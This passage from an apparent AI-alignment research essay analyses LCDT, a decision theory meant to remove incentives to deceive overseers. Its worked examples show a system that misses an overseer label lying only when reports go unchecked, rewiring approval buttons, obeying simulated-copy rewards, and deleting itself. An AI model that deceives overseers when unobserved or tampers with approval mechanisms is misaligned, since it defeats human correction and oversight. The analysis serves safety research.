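The cut can't prevent collusion that needs no influence. If the system expects every later instance to answer "50%", then "50%" is its best answer now. The real result breaks this pattern because October's instance does best by forecasting honestly, so September's does best by predicting an honest forecast, and so does August's. That reasoning also requires a prior under which the system expects its later self to do what it will then have reason to do.

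Arun also mentions LCDT as a possible remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts, such as those that come true by influencing voters, but says it has its own problems and would need changes to work here.

### A thousand copies and a simple program

The cases so far involve agents that the system can affect. A commenter on LCDT, who credited the idea to James Lucassen, described a problem caused by copies that the system can't affect. A hostile agent runs 1,000 simulated copies of an LCDT system and rewards each copy that takes a certain action. The real system knows about the scheme and can't tell whether it is one of the copies, so it may take that action in the real world.

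LCDT's cut doesn't help, because the hostile agent can leave the rewards to a program that checks whether the copy took the action. The path then runs from the copy's action through the program to the reward, with no labelled decision on it. The program fails the adaptation test because it would keep giving rewards regardless of their effects. A goal-directedness score with a low threshold might label the program as an agent, but it would also label every program that checks an answer, making LCDT indifferent to all automatically marked work. Labelling the decision of the agent who wrote the program doesn't help either, because that decision came before the copy's and so isn't on the path from the copy's action to the reward.

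What matters instead is how likely the system thinks it is to be a copy. Philosophers disagree about how to calculate this, and the two main methods give very different answers. *Halfing* starts with the probability that the scheme exists and divides it equally among the instances in that world. *Thirding* also gives a world more weight the more instances it contains. With one real system and 1,000 possible copies, the results are:

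| Probability that the scheme exists | Chance of being a copy (halfing) | Chance of being a copy (thirding) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 9% |

Suppose the scheme has a 1% chance of existing, a copy gets a reward of 1 for taking the hostile agent's action, and the real system gets a reward of 1 for doing its job. A system that uses thirding obeys the hostile agent, and one that uses halfing does its job. But halfing is only a partial defence, because the hostile agent can increase the copies' reward. If that reward were 200, a system with even a 1% chance of being a copy would expect more reward from obeying than from doing its job.

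In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study the same kind of reasoning in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, the chooser normally takes both boxes, since the choice can't change what is in them. But if choosers think there is an even chance that they are a simulation the predictor is running, the expected payoff is $499,500 higher for taking only the opaque box, because a simulated choice determines whether the money goes in. Any credence above about one in a thousand in being a simulation is enough to favor taking one box.

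Cooper and colleagues want causal decision theory to recommend the policy that a person would have chosen in advance, and they prove that, under certain conditions, suitable beliefs about being a simulation can make it do so. This result is a drawback for a designer who wants the system to ignore its copies. In the post on prosaic alignment, evhub suggested that the right variant of causal decision theory would avoid problems caused by coordination between similar reasoners. Cooper and colleagues' examples show that the decision theory can't guarantee this by itself, because its recommendations change with the system's beliefs about where it is.

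The commenter suggested giving the system better beliefs or a different decision theory, and thought that ordinary training might already produce good enough beliefs in some models. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises a current version of the worry, the speculative possibility that a short-sighted AI might believe it is in a future AI's simulation. In Arun's version, a forecaster gives the answers that future AIs would reward, even on questions that will be settled before those AIs have any power. Arun notes that training would tend to remove this habit, because such answers lose the model real rewards, but that the pressure might be too weak. It would be weakest where the hostile agent asked for something that did not reduce the model's reward in training.

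### What a criterion for copies would have to say

A criterion that covers simulated people would have to state which inputs a simulation must share with a person before it gets the person's label. LCDT's purpose suggests that these should include lies, threats and offers. The criterion would also have to distinguish repairing a simulation from manipulating it. Running Hugh more carefully brings the simulation closer to the real Hugh, while rewriting him to always say yes takes it further away. Developers can check individual answers against a real person's, but HCH as a whole has never existed, so they would have no record of its answers for comparison.

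A causal graph may contain no arrow between a system and its copies. Cooper and colleagues represent the connection by a function from the agent's policy to the policy of whatever resembles it. If the two policies are always equal, the other thing is in effect a copy, whether it sees everything the agent sees or merely acts the same way. The function can also represent looser resemblances. In one example, Dorothea's twin cooperates with probability 1/6 if Dorothea never cooperates and 5/6 if she always does. One way to model this is to have the twin simulate Dorothea three times and usually follow the majority. The twin faces the choice twice, so there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and under thirding Dorothea has only a one in seven chance of being real.

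A safety rule would do better with a narrower criterion, because otherwise any sufficiently similar reasoner could make the system doubt where it was. The system's designers could also extend LCDT's method and have the system make every choice as though it were the instance its developers deployed. The hostile agent's copies would make the same assumption and ignore the rewards. The system would get only $1,000 from Newcomb's predictor, which seems a small sacrifice. It would also behave the same way in its developers' tests as in real use, which is what Hubinger wanted from LCDT. Designers would still need a criterion for which instance that is when developers run thousands of identical, real instances at once.

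## What a wrong label does to the safety guarantee

In the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Hubinger's guarantee was that a system misbehaves in deployment if and only if it misbehaves in training. Developers could then adjust the system until it behaved well in training, and release it without worrying that it had behaved well only because they were watching.

Several things have to be true for this to work:

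- The system keeps using LCDT. Hubinger argued that it would, because a system that assumes it can't influence its later decisions sees no point in changing how it will make them.
- The labels cover everyone whose reaction could give the system a reason to behave differently under observation, especially the people who decide whether to release or retrain it.
- Training offers the same temptations as deployment. In Shimi and Hubinger's test problem, the system has the same two actions in both. A system that first comes across an unlocked safe after its release might rob it without ever having hidden anything.
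- The developers notice faults and can correct them. Collman pointed out that an LCDT system has no reason to hide its faults, but no reason to reveal them either. Shimi didn't know how to correct a bad incentive once developers had found it, and said that LCDT wasn't meant to solve that problem.

Whether the system keeps using LCDT also depends on the labels. If its own later decisions aren't labeled as an agent's, it may see a benefit in changing them. Shimi and Hubinger found that even the version of LCDT that lets influence pass through one other decision would modify itself in all but one of the test problems that allowed self-modification. A commenter imagined a system that accepts it can't influence its future self, but notices that changing a few logic gates in a certain processor would get it what it wants. Missing the system's future self is therefore more serious than missing a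 bystander, because the developers could lose the whole rule rather than its protection of one person.

### A false report

An example with invented numbers shows how failing to label an overseer as an agent breaks the guarantee. A system writes a report and gains 10 units of utility if the overseer approves it. The overseer approves a false report with probability 0.9 and an honest one with probability 0.3. Fabricating the false report reduces the system's utility by 1.

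If the overseer isn't labelled as an agent, the system counts the full effect of its report on her. Lying is worth 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8 and honesty is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3, so it lies. If she is labelled as an agent, LCDT deletes the arrow from the report to her decision. With a 50:50 prior over lying and honesty, the system expects approval with probability 0.6 whatever it writes, so honesty is worth 6 and lying is worth 5. Another prior would change both values by the same amount, so honesty would still be worth 1 more.

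The labelled system is honest only because lying reduces its payoff more. If an honest report needed research that reduced the payoff by 2, honesty would be worth 4 and the system would fabricate. But it would fabricate during training as well as afterwards, and it would have no reason to put effort into making the lie convincing. Its developers would see careless fabrications from the start, which is how the guarantee is supposed to work.

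The unlabelled overseer is more dangerous because the system might lie only when nobody checks. Suppose the developers compare reports with the original records during training, so a false report has a 0.2 probability of being approved. Lying is then worth 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1, while honesty is still worth 3.

| | Reports checked, as in training | Reports unchecked, as in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer labelled | Honesty wins by 1 | Honesty wins by 1 |
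| Overseer missed | Honesty wins by 2 | Lying wins by 5 |

A system that can tell the two situations apart will be honest throughout training and lie after its release. The developers would have no warning from its behaviour, since both systems write honest reports when someone checks them. If the system can't tell, its choice depends on how likely it thinks a check is. If it gives a check probability *t*, lying is worth 8 − 7*t*, which is more than honesty is worth when *t* is below 5/7. Developers could keep the system honest by checking three in four reports for as long as it was in use, but they would then be relying on the checks rather than on LCDT.

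### When a missed agent does no harm

Some missed labels leave the guarantee intact. Suppose the system sends its report to an assistant, who summarises it for the overseer, and only the overseer is labelled as an agent. The path from the system to the overseer runs through the assistant, and LCDT deletes its last arrow, from the assistant to the overseer. Misleading the assistant can't win approval in the system's calculation, so the system has no incentive to mislead the assistant. The system would have an incentive if the assistant could also approve reports or knew a password useful to the system.

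A missed agent is therefore a problem only if the system can benefit from influencing that agent along a path that LCDT leaves open. Everitt and colleagues give a graphical criterion for finding such paths and prove it sound and complete for a single decision-maker, so it flags every variable a system could have a reason to control and no others. Designers could apply the LCDT cuts first, run the criterion on what remains, and have people inspect the flagged variables. Any unlabelled human among them would be a mistake worth correcting at once. This would take much less work than reviewing every node, but it can only be as reliable as the graph. In the actor-critic example, the same kind of analysis wrongly found no problem because the modeller had labelled only the critic.

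The arrows can be wrong even when the labels are right. A world model might contain an arrow straight from the report to the approval, bypassing the overseer. LCDT would delete the arrow into her decision and keep the direct one. If that arrow carried the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the system would again compare 8 with 3. Training the whole system on its success would reward this error, just as it would reward dropping the label in the door example. Checking only the labels would not reveal the error, because the overseer is correctly labeled.

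### Labels that apply by degrees

Both of the goal-directedness measurements described earlier give a number, so a designer might prefer to weaken an arrow in proportion to that number instead of choosing a threshold for deleting it. In the false-report example, the two reports differ by 0.6 in their chance of approval, which is worth 6 to the system. A label that removes a share *w* of the overseer's influence leaves a difference of 6(1 − *w*). Lying pays if this is more than the cost of fabricating:

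6(1 − *w*) > 1, so *w* < 5/6

When a label removes 80% of the influence, the system still lies every time, rather than 80% less often, because lying is still ahead by 0.2. When the label removes 85%, the system never lies.

The share needed for honesty rises with the value of approval:

| Value of approval | Lying pays if the label removes less than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 83.3% of the influence |
| 100 | 98.3% |
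| 1,000 | 99.8% |

Reducing the effort of fabrication tenfold has the same effect as making approval ten times more valuable. A more capable system would probably need less effort to lie and would also be better at it, so a partial label that kept one system honest might fail on its successor.

Partial labels would also give the least protection to people whose behaviour is hardest to predict. The warehouse worker who picks the right parcel 80% of the time scores 28% of the maximum on MEG. If a label removed 28% of the system's influence on that worker, the system would still gain 3.3 by lying to the worker, based on the numbers above.

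This kind of measurement is more useful for deciding whether to label a node than how strong the label should be. The designer can still delete the whole arrow if there is a one-in-five chance that a node represents a person.

### Why planning finds the missing label

If a labeller misses one person in 100 and its mistakes are independent, a system that deals with 100 people has a 63% chance of meeting at least one person the labeller has missed. The consequences depend on how the system looks for plans.

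Suppose the system has an hour to spend on persuading one of 100 reviewers, 99 of whom have labels. By its own calculation, it gains only from persuading the unlabelled reviewer, so it spends the hour on that person. Picking a reviewer at random would put that person at risk one time in 100, but the system picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which puts them at risk every time.

The missed reviewer may be worse off with LCDT than without it. An ordinary planner would spread its manipulation over all 100 reviewers or concentrate on the most gullible. LCDT makes the other 99 unattractive targets, so all the effort goes to the missed one. The system could manipulate far fewer people on average while the danger to that reviewer rises.

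A better planner makes this worse. A system that considers a million plans will probably find the one that works through the missed reviewer, which a system that considers only ten may never find. Tests with a weak planner can therefore make a set of labels look safer than it will be with a stronger one.

A designer might tell the system not to influence anything that counts as an agent at any level of detail. That rule would protect the overseer even when another modeller has drawn them as a chain of parts. But training that rewards successful plans can remove the agent label from a person, and it can also favour descriptions in which no agent appears at any level.

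### The burnt kite

Deleting an arrow removes the system's incentive to manipulate someone, but also its incentive to avoid harming them. Collman and Hubinger discuss this drawback in their exchange about the kite, and it arises even when every label is correct.

Collman supposed that the system's prior gave burning the kite a probability of 10%. The system then starts out 90% sure that the owner will be able to fly the kite and 10% sure that the owner will only be able to gesture angrily. LCDT holds those probabilities fixed even while the system considers burning the kite.

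Collman saw two ways to interpret this. The system might conclude that setting fire to the kite does nothing. But nearly every action changes somebody's future options at least slightly, so a system that reasoned this way would conclude that it could hardly affect anything. Alternatively, the system might believe both that the kite is almost certainly gone and that its owner is probably still flying it. Hubinger accepted this contradiction but asked what bad things the system would do.

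With a wrong label, the system might burn the kite. Suppose its goal assigns 5 to the owner flying the kite and 0.1 to the warmth from burning it. If the system leaves the kite alone, the owner will certainly fly it.

| | Leave the kite | Burn the kite |
|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 5 | 0.1 |
| Value according to LCDT | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The system burns the kite, even though its goal gives the owner's flying fifty times the value of the warmth. Giving the system a kinder goal doesn't help if the goal depends on what people are able to choose. Under LCDT, raising the value of flying from 5 to 5,000 would add the same amount to both options, so burning would still score 0.1 higher.

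Collman suggested that the modeller could remove the contradiction by placing a node for people's future options directly after the system's decision, routing the decision's effects through that node, and treating the node as part of an agent. LCDT would then delete the arrow from the decision to the node, and the system would consistently predict that its attempt to burn the kite will fail. Collman saw that with this change the system might predict that most of its actions do almost nothing, and didn't think it would prevent harmful side effects. The system would have no reason to burn the kite for warmth if it expected the fire to fail, but it would predict no harm from trying for some other reason.

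### A system that deletes itself

Collman answered Hubinger's question with the example of a system that deletes itself to free disk space. If the space is worth 1 and the work of its later self is worth 100, deletion is actually worth 1 and carrying on is worth 100. An LCDT system counts the later self's 100 whether or not it deletes itself, so it compares 101 with 100 and chooses deletion.

Hubinger's reply that developers would catch this in training is convincing. A system that has deleted itself stops working, so the developers can't miss the deletion, and they can restore the system from a copy. They could then add a penalty of 2 for deletion. A program would have to apply the penalty, because if a person applied it, the system would ignore its influence on that person.

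Collman's wider concern was that a system making such trades would behave unacceptably with almost any goal, in almost any environment where it could harm people. Developers would have to find a version that consistently did the right thing in training. They could correct self-deletion and kite-burning with separate penalties, but each penalty would cover only a harm somebody had thought of. Imitating HCH would avoid the problem, as Hubinger said, but Collman's objection still applies to systems that act in the world to pursue their own goals.

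### What a false alarm costs

Wrongly labelling something as an agent has two effects. The more obvious is that the system can no longer use it, as with the voice-operated lock. The other is that rewards or penalties that come through it no longer influence the system's choices. If the label were on the sensor that supplies its rewards, the system would see all its options as equally good. If the label were on a program that applies penalties, the system would ignore those penalties, and the developers would have to change its goal instead.

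The other effect is that the system ignores harm that passes through the mislabelled thing. Suppose a warehouse system can run a machine at a high temperature, which saves 1 each time. Once in 1,000 runs, the heat sets off the automatic sprinklers, which ruin stock worth 10,000. The expected loss is 10 per run, so a system that accounted for the sprinklers would keep the machine cool. If the sprinklers are labelled as an agent, LCDT treats their behaviour as fixed, and the system runs the machine hot every time.

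This system behaves the same way in training and deployment, so the guarantee holds, but the developers may miss the fault. If they run the machine 1,000 times in training, there is a 37% chance that the sprinklers never go off. Over 100,000 runs after release, they would go off about 100 times. Hubinger's reply about self-deletion works best for harms that happen often and immediately. For rare harms, developers need to look at what the system chooses and why, since the results may look good.

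Assuming the worst about other agents wouldn't help. Shimi and Hubinger considered a variant called Nash LCDT, which makes the same cuts and then assumes that the other agents will do whatever leaves the system with the least utility. In the warehouse, such a system would expect the sprinklers to ruin the stock whether the machine was hot or cool, so it would still run the machine hot to save 1. Shimi and Hubinger rejected the variant partly because such a pessimistic system seemed unlikely to be competitive.

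Another possible repair, counting the harm that runs through labelled nodes but not the benefits, would save the kite but would not stop the system from lying in the false-report example. The system would calculate each option's value with and without the arrow, then use the lower of the two. Burning the kite would be worth 0.1 and leaving it 4.5, so the system would leave it. In the false-report example, lying is worth 8 with the arrow and 5 without it, while honesty is worth 3 with it and 6 without it. The lower values are 5 for lying and 3 for honesty, so the system lies. Disapproval is a harm that reaches the system through the overseer, so a system that counts it has a reason to avoid it by deceiving her.

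A designer could instead list particular harms that the system must always count, such as fires and floods. This would be safer than counting every loss, as long as the list left out anything that depended on a person's opinion of the system. Writing this list would require the same kind of judgement as writing a list of agents.

### Rewired buttons

Even with perfect labels, the system could still change what people's choices bring about. In Collman's example, a person is deciding whether to press button A or button B, and the system rewires the buttons so that each does what the other used to do. This doesn't influence which button the person presses, but it reverses the result. LCDT doesn't prevent this, because the path from the system to the wiring contains no decision by another agent.

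Suppose the overseer judges the report by pressing one of two buttons, "approve" or "reject", and the system can rewire them so that both record an approval. If rewiring uses up 2 units of payoff, it is worth 10 − 2 = 8. With a correct label and a 50:50 prior, an honest report is worth 6 and a false one 5, so the system rewires the buttons and writes whichever report takes the least effort. Unlike most of LCDT's predictions about people, the 8 is accurate, because the buttons record an approval whatever the overseer thinks of the report.

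Shimi hadn't considered this situation, but thought it would count as open misbehaviour rather than deception. The system expects nothing it does to influence the overseer's choice, so it won't make an effort to conceal the wiring. Collman agreed that this would often make the problem easy to detect and fix in training. But if developers keep correcting the cases they notice, only the ones they miss will remain. If there were 100 ways to rewire the buttons and the developers could spot 95 of them, repeated correction would leave a system that used one of the other five, which would look like concealment even though the system had never tried to conceal anything.

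Collman concluded that LCDT needs a stronger assumption, under which the system believes it also can't influence the effects of other agents' decisions. That would rule out rewiring, but it would also rule out much ordinary work. In the door example, pressing the button opens the door, so the person's decision to open it no longer makes a difference. A system that couldn't change the effects of the person's decision couldn't press the button. Most useful actions change the effects of somebody's choices, so a workable version would need to distinguish opening a door from tampering with a ballot, and labeling the person as an agent doesn't make that distinction.

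A system can also influence people without having any reason to. A comment under *counterfactual control incentives* describes a recommender that ignores its own influence on a user's opinions. To add some numbers, suppose the user clicks on 50% of cat posts and 30% of panda posts, but after seeing one panda post will click on 80% of later ones. Five panda posts would get 0.3 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.5 clicks on average, and five cat posts would get 2.5. The recommender ignores the change in taste, so it expects only 1.5 clicks from the panda posts and shows cats. It could have got more clicks by manipulating the user, and it didn't. But the comment points out that the graph still has an arrow from the posts to the user's opinion, so the cat posts may change the user's tastes as well. LCDT would have the same limitation.

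### Comparing the two errors

The two errors differ most in how likely developers are to find them. If an overseer isn't labelled as an agent, the system has a reason to behave well under observation, so tests of its behaviour may never reveal the mistake. Labelling a non-agent as an agent doesn't give the system that reason, so developers will usually notice that the system won't use a lock or respond to a sensor, although they may not notice that it ignores a rare flood.

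A designer who is unsure about a node can compare the expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the node is an agent, *M* the cost of leaving a real agent unlabelled, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Labelling the node is better if:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, so *p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*)

If missing an agent would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the designer should label anything with more than about a 1% chance of being one. This supports Shimi and Hubinger's preference for labelling generously. But the harm from each error varies from node to node. Failing to use a voice-operated lock is an inconvenience, while ignoring the effect of heat on sprinklers could destroy a warehouse. If the two errors were equally harmful, the threshold would rise to 50%, and the designer might do better to label the sprinklers and separately forbid the system to run the machine hot.

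Labelling many nodes as agents may also leave a system able to use so little that it isn't worth building. Its developers would then be tempted to remove labels until it became useful, and the labels whose removal helped most would include those on people it could gain from manipulating. It would be safer to remove a label only when the developers had evidence, other than improved performance, that the node was a device.

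How much a missed agent matters also depends on the other safeguards. Holtman thought LCDT could be a useful part of a safe design but wouldn't suppress deception perfectly. He rated it about as highly as limiting how far ahead a system plans, or making it care much less about later rewards. If developers also limit the planning horizon, a missed overseer is at risk only from plans that bring reward quickly. The false report would still do so, but a system that gets no reward for anything after training would have no reason to behave well in training in order to reach deployment.

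 Developers should therefore not rely on LCDT as a system's only safeguard while its labels remain uncertain.

### Later proposals that still need marks

Arun mentions that LCDT could be used against self-fulfilling forecasts, but this use would still require labeling agents. A published election forecast may affect voters, donors, campaign staff and programs that trade on the result, and the system could still benefit from its influence on any of these that weren't labeled as agents.

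Labelling all of them might not be enough either. Suppose a candidate will win with probability 0.9 if the system forecasts a win and 0.2 if it forecasts a loss (the numbers are invented). Forecasting a win is then correct 90% of the time and forecasting a loss 80% of the time, so a system that accounts for its influence on the result forecasts a win. An LCDT system with a 50:50 prior over its own forecast gives the candidate a 0.55 probability of winning whichever forecast it makes, so it also forecasts a win. With two possible forecasts and an even prior, the cut never changes the choice, because both systems forecast a win exactly when the two probabilities of winning add up to more than 1.

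A different prior can change the forecast. If the system gives only a 30% probability to forecasting a win, it expects the candidate to win with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and forecasts a loss. Neither answer is a prediction of what would have happened if nobody had published a forecast, which is probably what the developers want to know. To predict that, the system would have to replace the missing input with "no forecast" instead of an average over its own possible forecasts. This could be one of the changes Arun thinks LCDT would need.

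Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a related method that doesn't require anyone to identify agents. Designers mark some parts of the world as "delicate", meaning that the system should not use them as a means to an end. They then train the system to maximise only the part of its effect on reward that doesn't pass through anything delicate. In the false-report example, they could mark the overseer's beliefs as delicate. The reports would then differ only in the reward lost by fabricating, so the honest report would score 1 higher, as it does under LCDT.

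This makes agent labels less necessary. The designers could mark the overseer's beliefs even in the drawing that splits her into parts, where the adaptation test finds no agent. They could leave the sprinklers unmarked without deciding whether sprinklers have goals. The marks are also part of the training objective, so the system might not need its own labelled graph when it makes a choice.

But a missing mark has much the same effect as a missing label. If the designers marked the overseer's beliefs but forgot to mark her signature, the system could still learn to swap the form she signs. The method also ignores harm that passes through delicate variables because, like LCDT, it removes the system's reason to control them without giving it a reason to leave them alone. Designers who want the overseer's beliefs to stay accurate would have to require that separately.
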